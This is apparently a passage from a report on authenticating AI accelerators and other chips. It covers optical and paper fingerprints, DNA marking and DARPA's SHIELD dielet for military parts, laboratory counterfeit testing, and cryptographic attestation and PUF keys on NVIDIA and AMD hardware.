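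Ravikanth Pappu and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab ran one of the two founding experiments in 2002. They made epoxy tokens, 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres, with glass beads inside. The materials cost about one cent per token. Laser light scatters among the beads and forms speckle, a pattern of bright and dark spots that changes even if a bead moves by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A camera recorded the speckle, and software reduced it to a 2,400-bit key.

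The team lit four tokens from 144 angles each, producing 576 keys and 165,600 pairs of unlike keys. The keys in these pairs differed in half their bits on average. Rereading a token at the same angle after routine handling produced a key that differed from the first in about a quarter of its bits. The best threshold for separating matching keys from unlike ones was a 41% difference. At that threshold, the calculated false rejection rate was about 1 in 100, and the team's fitted curve for unlike keys implies that roughly 3 in 1,000 of them would pass. Combining readings from several angles quickly lowers these single-reading rates. However, four tokens is a small sample, and about a quarter of the unlike pairs came from one token at two different angles.

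The tokens also revealed tampering. After the team drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide and a millimetre deep in one token, 46% of the bits in its key changed, which was over the limit.

In 2005 James Buchanan, Russell Cowburn and colleagues showed that the token was unnecessary because ordinary surfaces have their own fingerprints. They scanned a laser across ordinary paper, plastic cards and cardboard and measured the reflected light at four angles. As Weiss describes it, points brighter than average became ones and dimmer points became zeros. Each fingerprint took up 200 to 500 bytes (Dumé, 2005, *Surfaces have built-in “fingerprints”*). The system could still recognise a sheet of paper after the team screwed it into a ball, soaked it in water, baked it at 180 °C, scribbled on it and scrubbed it.

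Accounts conflict on the chance that two sheets of paper have indistinguishable fingerprints. Scientific American's *Paper's Natural 'Fingerprint' Could Be Built-In Passport Protection* gives less than 1 in 10⁷², while Dumé gives 1 in 10²⁷. One of them has probably swapped the digits. Both give 1 in 10²⁰ for smoother surfaces such as plastic cards. Neither reports how many sheets the team scanned. No experiment could observe such rare events, so the figures must come from extending a curve far beyond the data. Weiss adds that some of the researchers had financial ties to a company making the scanner.

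Toreini and colleagues shone light through the paper instead of reflecting it off the surface. Their method needs only a lamp and one photograph from an ordinary camera. A printed box shows the software where to look and how to rotate the image. Filters pick out the texture, and the software converts it into 2,048 bits, along with a mask that excludes unreliable spots such as pen marks. The distance between two fingerprints is

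*d* = (bits that differ and are usable in both) ÷ (bits usable in both).

A value near 0.5 suggests two different sheets, and a much smaller one suggests the same sheet. Toreini and colleagues reported no false acceptances or false rejections in their data, and found that the fingerprints remained usable after crumpling, soaking, heating and scribbling. Finding no errors in that collection is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate of 1 in 10²⁰ would be.

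Nakra and colleagues cite error rates from 1 in 10¹⁰ down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ for methods that map the slope of the paper surface. But they say that no one has thoroughly tested the standard quality measures on systems ready for use. No one has worked out how to distinguish natural wear from an attack either, so an inspector who got a failed reading would not know whether the operator had tampered with the mark or cleaning had worn it.

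Silicon can carry optical fingerprints too. *Optical nano artifact metrics using silicon random nanostructures* (2016) describes random structures made from arrays of pillars, each 100 nanometres high, in squares 20 micrometres across. It also compares genuine devices with five kinds of deliberate clone, which is a harder test than comparing one random object with another. The clones' optical measurements differed statistically from those of the genuine devices.

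*Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes patterns of pillars in the filler areas of photonic chips, which carry data as light. Tests on fabricated structures agreed well with simulations, and the patterns need no extra manufacturing steps. Because the designer chooses the size and spacing of the pillars, a pattern is closer to a hidden mark than to a random fingerprint, and a factory with the design could presumably reproduce it.

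### A worked matching example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A label has a fingerprint of 256 bits. When an inspector reads the same label again, noise changes about 15 bits (6%). The fingerprints of two different labels differ in about 128 bits (50%). The system passes a label if its fingerprint differs from the recorded one in no more than 64 bits (25%).

If the bits are independent, comparing two different labels is like tossing a coin 256 times. The average number of differences is 128 and the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The pass limit is therefore eight standard deviations below the average. Adding up the chances of every result from 0 to 64 gives

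P(false acceptance) = Σₖ₌₀⁶⁴ C(256, *k*) ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶,

where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. The result is of the order of 1 in 10¹⁶. False rejection is even rarer, because noise would have to change at least 65 bits when it normally changes about 15, with a standard deviation of less than 4.

These figures apply when the inspector compares a label with one record. If she searches ten million records, a wrong label has ten million chances to pass, and the probability of a false match rises to about 2 in a billion.

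Independence between bits is a much bigger assumption. Neighbouring parts of a texture resemble each other, so real fingerprints contain less variety than their length suggests. Toreini and colleagues found that their 2,048 bits varied only as much as 807 independent bits would. At that ratio, 256 bits would be equivalent to about 100 independent bits, and the chance of false acceptance would be about 3 in 10 million. Pappu's 2,400 bits varied only as much as 233 independent bits, which would reduce 256 bits to about 25 and let about 7 wrong labels in 1,000 pass. A designer therefore has to measure this variation before quoting an error rate.

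The calculation also applies only to labels that differ from the original by chance, not to one that a forger has built to resemble the original after studying it.

### The reader, the record and the attachment

Practical problems usually defeat real systems long before the arithmetic fails. A reader with a dirty lens or poor alignment can reject genuine labels, and staff may respond by loosening the pass limit. An operator under inspection who owns the reader can make it display a pass for anything. Pappu's team proposed a partial answer for untrusted readers. A trusted reader first records a token's responses to several randomly chosen laser angles, and the checker keeps these records secret. The checker later asks the untrusted reader for the response at one of those angles, using each angle only once, so someone must have the token to answer.

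Errors in the record are harder to notice. A fake that a corrupt employee enrols will pass every later comparison, as would a chip altered before enrolment. If one such fake were enrolled for every million genuine labels, the risk would be about four billion times the false acceptance rate in the example above, so adding bits to the fingerprint would waste money. Nakra and colleagues discuss blockchains, shared ledgers that no single authority controls, as protection against later changes to a record, but a blockchain does not correct an entry that was false when it was made.

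A perfect match shows that the label is genuine, but the inspector still has to infer that the object it is attached to is genuine too. *DNA-Based Chemical Unclonable Functions for Cryptographic Anticounterfeit Tagging of Pharmaceuticals* points out that counterfeiters can exploit the separation between packaging and product, and recommends marking the dose itself. Bansal and colleagues note that marks on packaging become useless once somebody repackages a drug. Even if the stickers in the Super Micro case had carried unclonable fingerprints, they could still have ended up on dummies.

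Marking a product directly takes more work than labelling it. According to EUIPO, the maker has to install equipment on the production line to record each item's signature, whereas labels with pre-recorded identifiers need only limited changes. But a label can be separated from the product it identifies. Tamper-evident packaging can reduce this risk, and WIPO's *How can technology help to fight counterfeits?* recommends it alongside codes and authentication marks for medicines. Packaging protects a product only until somebody legitimately opens it, however, which for a server happens on delivery. According to ISO, authentication often concentrates on the packaging for goods that sell quickly and on the product itself for goods with longer lives. Accelerators are in the second group.

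### Marks on a working accelerator

An accelerator is a difficult place for a mark because it runs hot for years, a metal cooling plate presses against the top of the package, and technicians may replace parts around it. ISO also advises against any authentication method that affects a product's function in an uncontrolled way. That probably rules out a label between the package and the cooling plate, because the label would impede heat flow.

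The published heat tests come from other settings. Buchanan's team baked paper at 180 °C and could still identify it. *DNA storage*, a review of DNA as a medium for medical data, reports that DNA inside silica particles survived temperatures up to 200 °C. Unprotected DNA is less stable, and Kuzdraliński and colleagues list heat, humidity and ultraviolet light among the things that damage it. Data-centre chips normally run below about 100 °C, so both results are encouraging for everyday use, but neither test reproduced years of heating and cooling under a metal plate. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, so removing and resoldering a package would expose a mark to higher temperatures than either test did.

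Everything in the following table is inference from these results and from the way servers are built.

| Mark | Heat | Cooling plate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologram or colour-shifting ink | Glue or colours may deteriorate near the chip | Invisible under the plate, but usable on the case | A new case needs a new mark |
| DNA or chemical tracer | Silica-protected DNA may survive normal running, but soldering is doubtful | A sample from the package's edge might be enough | Cleaning may remove it, and contact may spread it to other parts |
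| Copy-detection pattern | The finest dots must stay sharp for years | A camera needs a clear view | Scratches and solvents may cause false rejections |
| Radio tag | The tag's own chip and glue set the limit | Metal interferes with the signal, so the tag needs a place outside | A tag on the case says nothing about replaced boards |
| Surface fingerprint | Metal, ceramic and silicon should last better than paper | Thermal paste covers the surface, and cleaning it may alter the texture | Work on the surface may require new enrolment |

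The most promising place for a fingerprint is probably the exposed edge of the package or the bare board beside it, where an inspector could take an image without removing the cooling plate. A fingerprint of the package would detect a replaced GPU package, which a fingerprint of the board would not, provided the fingerprint reader could cope with dust and scratches. After any repair that changed the surface, a trusted person would have to confirm the chip's identity in some other way before recording a new fingerprint. Otherwise, the repair shop would become the easiest place to introduce a substitute.

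## What marking and testing did in the electronics trade

The US military has spent more than a decade trying to keep fake chips out of its equipment. It has required DNA tags on spare chips, paid for the design of an authentication chip about as wide as a human hair, and relied on laboratories to examine suspect parts. Most of these chips were ordinary components, often so old that their makers no longer sold them.

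### Where the fakes came from

Military aircraft often stay in service after their chips go out of production. Once the maker and its authorised distributors run out of stock, a repair shop has to use independent brokers, who buy from each other and from recyclers. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) traces one Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation. Any of those sellers could add a fake, and the final buyer can hardly check all 15 sets of papers.

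The electronics trade has no universally accepted definition of a counterfeit part, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* (2013). Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, lists seven types of counterfeit, which together cover more than copies.

| Type | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip from scrapped equipment, sold as new |
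| Re-marked | A chip with a false part number, date or grade |
| Overproduced | An extra chip that a contract factory made without permission |
| Out of specification | A chip that failed its maker's tests |
| Falsely documented | A chip with forged certificates or history |
| Cloned | A copy by someone other than the original maker |
| Tampered | A chip that someone has altered to misbehave or do something hidden |

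In the first four types, the silicon usually comes from the real maker or its contractor. A factory mark would expose a clone that lacked it, but a recycled chip would still carry its genuine mark after ten years in a scrapped machine. To detect recycling, an inspector needs a record of the chip's age and history. Overproduced and failed chips are easier to catch if the maker marks chips only after they pass final testing, because those chips should never reach the marking step.

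### The 2012 investigations

The US Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), published that May, found 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits, covering more than a million parts, in transactions from 2009 and 2010. The committee traced about 100 cases back through the supply chain, and some 70% led to China, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) reported that the affected aircraft included C-130J and C-27J cargo planes and the Navy's P-8A surveillance plane. The committee blamed both the Department of Defense and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report suspect parts.

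The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried buying parts itself. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), its investigators invented a company with fictitious employees and references and applied to join three online trading platforms. Two admitted the company, and none contacted its references. The investigators then asked for quotes and received replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China.

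Of the 16 purchases, seven used real part numbers for obsolete or rare chips, five used real part numbers with dates after the maker had stopped production, and four used part numbers that did not exist. An independent laboratory judged all 12 purchases in the first two groups to be suspect counterfeits, the strongest term it uses. Vendors also supplied parts for all four of the part numbers that did not exist.

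All 16 parts came from China, from 13 vendors. However, GAO had asked for hard-to-find parts and picked from the cheapest offers, and it warned against using the results to estimate how common counterfeits were. The results do show that a buyer with an invented company could get fakes within weeks, and that some vendors would mark a chip with any number a customer asked for.

### DNA marks on military spares

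The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys spare parts for the US armed forces, responded by requiring suppliers to mark microcircuits with a DNA taggant from 15 November 2012. The taggant was plant-derived DNA from a single company, Applied DNA Sciences. The DLA's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) limits the rule to federal supply class 5962 and to parts sold directly to the agency. Chips already mounted on circuit boards were exempt.

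Each supplier had its own DNA mark, which identified the company that sold the chip, not necessarily the maker. Authorised distributors and approved testing firms could apply marks, and the testing firms did not need complete documents tracing a part to its maker. If a testing firm missed a fake, it would put an authentic mark on that chip.

The agency had first run trials in which one manufacturer marked about 14,000 parts in the United States and a factory abroad marked more than 350,000. An outside laboratory tried to defeat the marks by chemical and mechanical means and failed. In a trial implementation, the agency authenticated every swab suppliers sent in. These results suggest the marks worked on production lines and rarely caused false rejections. The agency did not publish a false acceptance rate or details of the attempted attacks.

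Chipmakers objected anyway. In an August 2012 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that "a counterfeiter need only mimic the material of the marker" (quoted in Keller, 2012, *Pentagon stirs up semiconductor industry with its requirement to mark parts*). The association also complained that manufacturers would have to alter long-established production processes in billion-dollar factories. An industry standards group asked whether the marking material would last, conduct electricity, release gas or support fungal growth. Many manufacturers and licensed distributors stopped bidding for the agency's contracts. Keller pointed out that if they all left, the only remaining suppliers would be brokers, who were among the most likely sources of counterfeits.

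The agency's trials partly addressed the objection about forgery, but marking did burden suppliers. AERI's *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014) puts the cost of preparing to apply marks at more than $50,000 per distributor. The agency began reimbursing suppliers for their annual licences. From 15 December 2014, it stopped requiring suppliers to mark chips and had its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, mark them instead, according to Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components*.

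This also changed what the mark could prove. A mark applied in Columbus shows that a chip passed through the agency's laboratory, and an inspector can use it to trace the supplier, lot and contract (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2014). This helps if a chip fails years later and nobody has kept its packaging. The agency relies on other checks for evidence that the chip was genuine when it arrived. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance Program* requires vendors to provide traceability documents or a test report before they ship.

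The scheme survived, but its supplier lost interest in the business. In early 2025 Applied DNA Sciences (2025) said it might sell its DNA tagging division, and in September it announced cuts in order to concentrate on holding cryptocurrency (Applied DNA Sciences, 2025). In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency asked industry for new or alternative technologies, though it did not give the supplier's troubles as its reason. Its request, *Advanced Microcircuit Traceability and Counterfeit Mitigation Solutions for DLA* (2026), calls for a durable mark that does not damage chips and that a contractor could apply to as many as 10,000 devices in seven days. Anyone planning to check marks on accelerators over many years would need to know who could read them if the company selling them closed.

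### SHIELD

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried an electronic mark instead. In February 2014 it announced Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), a programme to develop a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square that would cost less than a penny and sit inside another chip's package (DARPA, 2014). It awarded contracts of $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015).

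In SRI's version, as Bernstein and colleagues describe it, the factory programmed a secret 256-bit key into each dielet and enrolled the same key on a server. A technician then placed the dielet in a small recess in the package of the chip it was to protect. To check the chip, an inspector held a probe, connected to a phone or tablet, next to the package. Radio waves from the probe powered the dielet, which answered a challenge from the server as a cryptographic radio tag does. The exchange took one or two seconds.

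A dielet that someone could move to another chip would give little more protection than a sticker. To guard against this, the dielet described in DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* was fragile enough to break if anyone tried to remove it, and it had sensors that could record attempts to open, image or unsolder the chip. The sensors needed no power, so they could work in a crate or a warehouse.

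SRI built a dielet and fitted one into the package of a Xilinx programmable chip. In January 2019 DARPA was testing two prototypes and still aiming for a price of one cent, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, programme manager Serge Leef says a dielet costs less than a penny, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. Neither dielet figure seems to include installation. In SRI's supply model, a manufacturer would send finished chips to a separate facility and get them back with dielets installed. The handling alone would probably cost more than the dielet, and the extra stop would give thieves and counterfeiters another place to swap parts.

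Leef rated the technology at readiness level 6, meaning that engineers had demonstrated a working prototype in realistic conditions. DARPA was then looking for companies to develop it further, including a large defence contractor and some chipmakers. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and names no product that contains a dielet. The engineering apparently worked, but an authentication chip also needs a manufacturer willing to change its packages and somebody to run the server for decades. DARPA's next project, which Leef also managed, was meant to build security functions into the design of the main chip.

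### Laboratory inspection

Laboratories can examine chips that carry no special mark. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) applies when a buyer decides to use parts without a documented history going back to the maker. According to PJLA's *AS6171A Working Document* (2023), the laboratory examines a sample of the lot, beginning with the cheapest and easiest effective tests. By Azarian's count, the standard lists 69 possible defects in parts, such as broken internal wires, wrong materials and traces of earlier markings. Buyers choose how many tests to use based on the supplier and how bad a failure would be.

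GAO's purchases show which tests catch which faults. This table covers its seven purchases of obsolete and rare parts.

| Test | Typical sign of a fake | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, odd colours, inconsistent markings | 7 of 7 |
| Opening the package | Dies with the wrong or differing markings | 6 of 7 |
| Electron microscope | Fine traces of sanding and re-marking | 5 of 7 |
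| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the connecting leads | 4 of 7 |
| X-ray imaging | Dies of different sizes in one lot | 2 of 7 |
| Package dimensions | Wrong size | 1 of 7 |
| Solderability | Leads that do not take solder properly | 0 of 7 |

In one case, a strong solvent uncovered the remains of a different manufacturer's name and part number. In another, the maker of an amplifier used in the F-15 fighter confirmed that the date on the supposedly new parts was impossible. This check needed no laboratory equipment, but it depended on the maker still having its records. I-Connect007 describes a similar investigation of suspect memory chips, in which investigators built their case from six laboratory methods and discussions with the manufacturer because no single method would have been enough.

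Electrical tests range from simple measurements of current and voltage to running the chip through its functions. They can catch a part that fails at high temperature or runs slower than its label states, but they are less useful against a recycled chip that still works well. For X-ray imaging, the examiner ideally needs a genuine chip for comparison. SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022) advises comparing parts within the same lot if no such chip is available, but that would not expose a lot in which every part was the same fake.

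Inspection is fairly cheap for small components. NTS's *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs* gives a price of $800 to $2,000 for a typical lot of fewer than 200 parts, depending on whether visual inspection is enough or the laboratory has to destroy samples.

Destructive tests leave a gap because they can cover only a few parts. Suppose a lot of 200 chips contains ten fakes that look perfect from outside, and a laboratory opens five chips at random. The chance that at least one of the five is a fake is

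1 − C(190, 5) ÷ C(200, 5) ≈ 23%,

where C counts combinations, as in the label example. Even a flawless examination would therefore miss the fakes about three times in four. GAO's purchases suggest that mixed lots are a real problem, since several contained different dies under the same part number.

Examinations can miss fakes too. For a part of moderate risk, AS6171's target is 65% confidence of detecting each individual defect, and a fake usually has several. If a fake had three defects and the chances of detecting each were independent, the laboratory would miss all three only about 4% of the time (0.35³), provided it performed the tests at the level assumed in the standard.

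Foster (2022), a DLA official, reported that when several laboratories tested the same components, their error rates typically exceeded 10% and reached 64%, counting both missed counterfeits and false alarms. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate, and results improved from year to year as laboratories received feedback.

Richman (2022), a blind study at the University of Maryland, was more encouraging. It found that the standard's methods detected re-marked, recycled and cloned parts if laboratories followed them, and that visual inspection worked especially well. The laboratories still reported substantially different defects. These findings can both be true, since a crude fake has many faults and two examiners can reject it for different reasons. Detecting a careful forgery with only one fault would depend much more on who examined it.

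As of 2022, the published standard did not cover tampered chips. A chip with a hidden circuit can pass ordinary factory tests, so finding the circuit may require reconstructing the design from the chip itself. In *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, Das (2026) reported in April that a full revision of the standard was under way, with new methods for tampered chips and for complete assemblies such as circuit boards.

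### What carries over to AI accelerators

Marking accelerators should be much easier than marking military spares. The DLA had to deal with many suppliers and with old chips that their original makers no longer produced. Few companies make accelerators, so the mark could be applied at a handful of sites straight after final testing. The cost would be small, since even a $50,000 marking set-up would come to $5 per unit across 10,000 accelerators, and the servers seized in Malaysia were worth about $400,000 each.

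A programme that started now would miss accelerators already in use, as the DLA's critics said of older semiconductors. This problem should shrink faster for AI, because data centres replace accelerators within years, while the military may need the same amplifier for decades. An AI programme would have to drop the DLA's exemption for mounted chips, however, because accelerators usually reach customers on boards or inside servers, and the exemption would leave most of them unmarked.

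Laboratory inspection is harder to apply to AI chips. Opening an accelerator package destroys a product worth thousands of dollars, and SAE International intends X-ray fluorescence mainly for loose parts or parts removed from a board. The better tests for an installed accelerator are probably inspecting its surface and solder closely, comparing an X-ray image with the maker's, and running it at full speed. An older chip with new markings, like those in the fake graphics cards, should fail at least one of these tests.

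SHIELD's most useful feature for accelerators may be that an inspector could check a chip while the server was switched off. An accelerator needs power to use its own secret key, but a customs officer with a probe could in principle check a dielet in a shipping crate. The officer would still have to open the crate and reach the chip package, and the metal cooling plate might block the signal.

Industry resistance is likely to carry over to AI chips too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed what it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" for controlling exports, much as the association had opposed DNA marks in 2012. The earlier dispute partly supports the association's concern about cost and disruption. But a condition on every export licence would be harder for chipmakers to avoid than the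 DLA's contracts, which they could refuse while still selling to everyone else.

Even with full cooperation, none of these methods would detect diversion. A diverted accelerator has the right die and metals and an authentic mark, so a laboratory would correctly pass it as genuine. A dielet would give the correct reply in Shanghai or Texas, provided the probe could reach the server.

The DLA's later version of DNA marking comes closest to helping, because it links a chip to a particular contract. A similar mark on an accelerator could let investigators trace a seized unit to its first buyer. Serial numbers already do this at almost no cost, as they did for the Gigabyte server, so a mark would add value when smugglers have removed them. A mark hidden in the package would be harder to find and strip than a label, but it would help only after somebody had found the accelerator and taken a sample.

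## How a chip proves its identity electronically

Recent AI accelerators contain a secret key that can do much of what the Pentagon wanted from SHIELD's dielet, without a second chip in the package. The key is a long number that should exist nowhere else, and the accelerator can prove it holds the key without revealing it. The inspector's software, called the verifier, sends a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer. If the signed answer also describes the chip's firmware (the built-in software that runs it), it is called an attestation.

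### Keys, signatures and certificates

The method uses a pair of numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, while anyone may see the public key. A computer can easily work out the public key from the private one, but nobody has found a practical way to do the reverse. The chip uses its private key to compute a digital signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message:

*signature* = Sign(*private key*, *message*)

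Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. According to NVIDIA's white paper on its H100, each chip has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. An ordinary computer using the best known methods would need about 2¹⁹² steps to work out such a private key from the public one, so an attacker would have a better chance targeting the chip or its maker.

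A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not who holds that key. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a chip it made. To confirm that the maker's signing key is genuine, the verifier checks a chain of certificates, verifying each one with the public key in the one above. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the verifier must already have from a source it trusts.

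Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, extracted the five certificates in an H100's chain. Two come from the GPU. The other three, including the root, come from the driver, which is the software the server uses to control the GPU. The verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, because a malicious driver could otherwise supply a false root that makes every certificate below it appear valid.

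### A challenge and its answer

The following sequence for the H100 comes from NVIDIA's white paper and the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues. A "measurement" here is a hash, a short number computed from a file so that any change to the file produces a different number.

1. In the factory, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that it can set only once. It keeps the public key, signs a certificate for it and destroys all other copies of the private key.
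2. Whenever the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
3. The chip combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of some of the firmware to derive another private key, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with its identity key.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one use only.
5. The chip returns a report containing the nonce and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with the attestation key.
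6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

Like the fresh challenge to a cryptographic radio tag, the nonce stops anyone from reusing a recorded answer. It has at least 128 bits, so even after a trillion challenges, the chance that any two shared a nonce would be about 1 in 700 trillion. NVIDIA's verification service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects it if it is used again for the same chip.

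If NVIDIA learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate without touching the chip. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of any device identity certificate. A verifier without an internet connection can check a local copy of the status data, but the copy may not include recent revocations.

An operator can run the verifier on its own machine or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token that an inspector could file with her report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include the overall result, the nonce and certificate status.

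What a "pass" means depends on the policy used, though. NVIDIA's service can apply a policy that accepts known mismatches, and the requester can then apply their own. An inspector should set the policy herself, or at least find out which one produced the result.

The work of Gu and colleagues is useful because it doesn't depend entirely on NVIDIA's account. They ran the process on real H100s, intercepted the reports and read the driver's source code, but much of what happens inside the chip remained hidden from them. NVIDIA even named one internal processor as performing attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, with so much hidden, an outsider can check whether an answer is valid far more easily than they can check how well the chip protects the key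 used to sign it.

### Stored keys and keys from a PUF

A key stored in fuses remains as a physical pattern when the power is off, so a sufficiently good laboratory might be able to read it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip work out its key when needed instead of storing it. One common type uses SRAM, a fast memory that most chips already contain. Each SRAM cell is a nearly balanced circuit that settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny manufacturing differences make most cells repeat the same value each time. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip.

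*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes an exact physical copy of a physically unclonable function (PUF) as infeasible with current technology. It also lists circuit probing as a threat to every kind of PUF, so a chip with a PUF still needs tamper resistance.

The main engineering difficulty is noise. Some cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one start to the next. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, also names temperature, voltage and ageing as things that a PUF's responses must withstand. An optical fingerprint can pass with some wrong bits, but a cryptographic key must be exactly right. Karimian gives a formula for keys derived from body measurements that applies here too. If each bit has an independent chance *p* of changing, the chance of reproducing a key of *L*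 bits without any correction is

*P* ≈ (1 − *p*)ᴸ.

With a 1% error rate per bit, the chip would reproduce its 256-bit key correctly only about 8% of the time. At 6%, the noise level in the earlier label example, it would succeed about once in 8 million attempts.

Designers handle this with a fuzzy extractor, which *DUFT* (2026) describes as a combination of error correction and hashing. In a simple version, the chip chooses a random secret bit at enrolment and compares it with 15 memory cells, recording a 0 for each cell that matches and a 1 for each that differs. This record, called helper data, can be kept in ordinary memory. At the next start, the chip combines the helper data with the cells' new values to get 15 copies of the secret bit, a few of them wrong, and takes a majority vote to recover the bit.

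With a 6% error rate, the vote goes wrong about 7 times in 10 million, and a 256-bit key fails about once in 5,000 starts. This scheme uses 3,840 memory cells, or less than half a kilobyte. Practical designs can use more efficient codes that need fewer cells.

Ageing can use up that margin. If years of heat raised the error rate to 15%, the same design would fail in about one start in seven, and the verifier would reject a genuine accelerator. A designer therefore has to allow for the worst chip at the end of its life, not the average new one. Correcting more errors also has drawbacks. Karimian notes that, for body measurements, greater tolerance may require more helper data or leak more information about the secret.

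If more cells settle at 1 than at 0, or neighbouring cells tend to agree, an attacker can guess the key more easily. *DUFT* explains that hashing removes these visible patterns from the key. But hashing can't add unpredictability that the cells lacked.

A PUF also changes whom the inspector has to trust. With NVIDIA's fused key, she has to believe that NVIDIA destroyed every copy, which no test of the chip can confirm. With a PUF, the chip can derive the key pair itself and release only the public key, so the factory never needs to hold the private key. The maker still has to enrol the chip by signing a certificate for the public key, and the inspector could not tell if the maker had signed one for a key held in a computer instead of a chip. A PUF therefore protects well against a thief in the key-loading room or a laboratory examining an unpowered chip, but poorly against a dishonest maker.

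### What NVIDIA and AMD offer

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data so that the company running the server can't read it. The customer's work runs in a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the processor must support a feature called TDX if it is made by Intel, or SEV if it is made by AMD. A working H100 can't attest this way if the server's processor lacks the required feature.

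On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, a protected virtual machine can have one GPU or, in certain air-cooled servers, all eight. The data those eight exchange is unencrypted. On Blackwell, the next generation, a protected virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA's release notes also cover the H20 and H800, Hopper models designed for the Chinese market, so the technology isn't limited to chips that stay in friendly countries.

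In this mode, both the processor and the GPU have to attest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a remote party checks an Intel statement about the virtual machine together with NVIDIA's report on the GPU. Intel's verification service checks the Intel statement and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA.

These requirements have become less strict. An earlier version of NVIDIA's attestation toolkit listed only GPUs connected to a protected virtual machine. The current one adds "general GPU attestation", which works outside confidential mode and requires only a supported GPU and a way to collect the evidence. NVIDIA uses this approach in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre GPUs. In May, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the service's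 general release. A small program on each server collects evidence from the GPUs, daily or on demand, and sends it to NVIDIA for checking.

Fleet Intelligence provides attestation for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It also monitors Hopper GPUs but does not provide attestation for them. The H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper would therefore probably need confidential mode to prove their identity, while the Blackwell chips reported in Shanghai could prove theirs in an ordinary server.

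A GPU would prove its identity only if its operator ran the check. The operator installs the checking program and receives the results, and a GPU in ordinary mode works just as well unchecked. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) stresses that a verifier must be able to grant or withhold something based on the result, since results that nobody reads have no effect on security. An export authority would likewise have to attach a consequence to a missing result as well as a failed check.

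The service would also give NVIDIA information that an authority might want. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its remote verification. A GPU sold in Malaysia would look suspicious if its requests came from a Shanghai IP address. However, an IP address is weak evidence of location, and a smuggler has no reason to enrol in the service.

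AMD, NVIDIA's best-known competitor in data-centre GPUs, offers similar features. The AMD (2025) brochure for its MI350 series lists secure boot and built-in device identity and attestation. AMD (2026) has since launched the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X. Jon Peddie Research lists that chip as having a hardware root of trust, which is the part of a chip where all other security checks begin, and a protected environment that extends to connected devices.

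The IETF, an internet standards body, describes a public certificate service for AMD's server processors. Each certificate covers one physical processor with a particular set of firmware, and a chain of certificates links it to AMD's root certificate. An inspector could check an AMD processor's signature without asking the operator for the certificates. This is useful for a server that contains an AMD processor and another company's GPU, but the GPU still has to provide its own signature.

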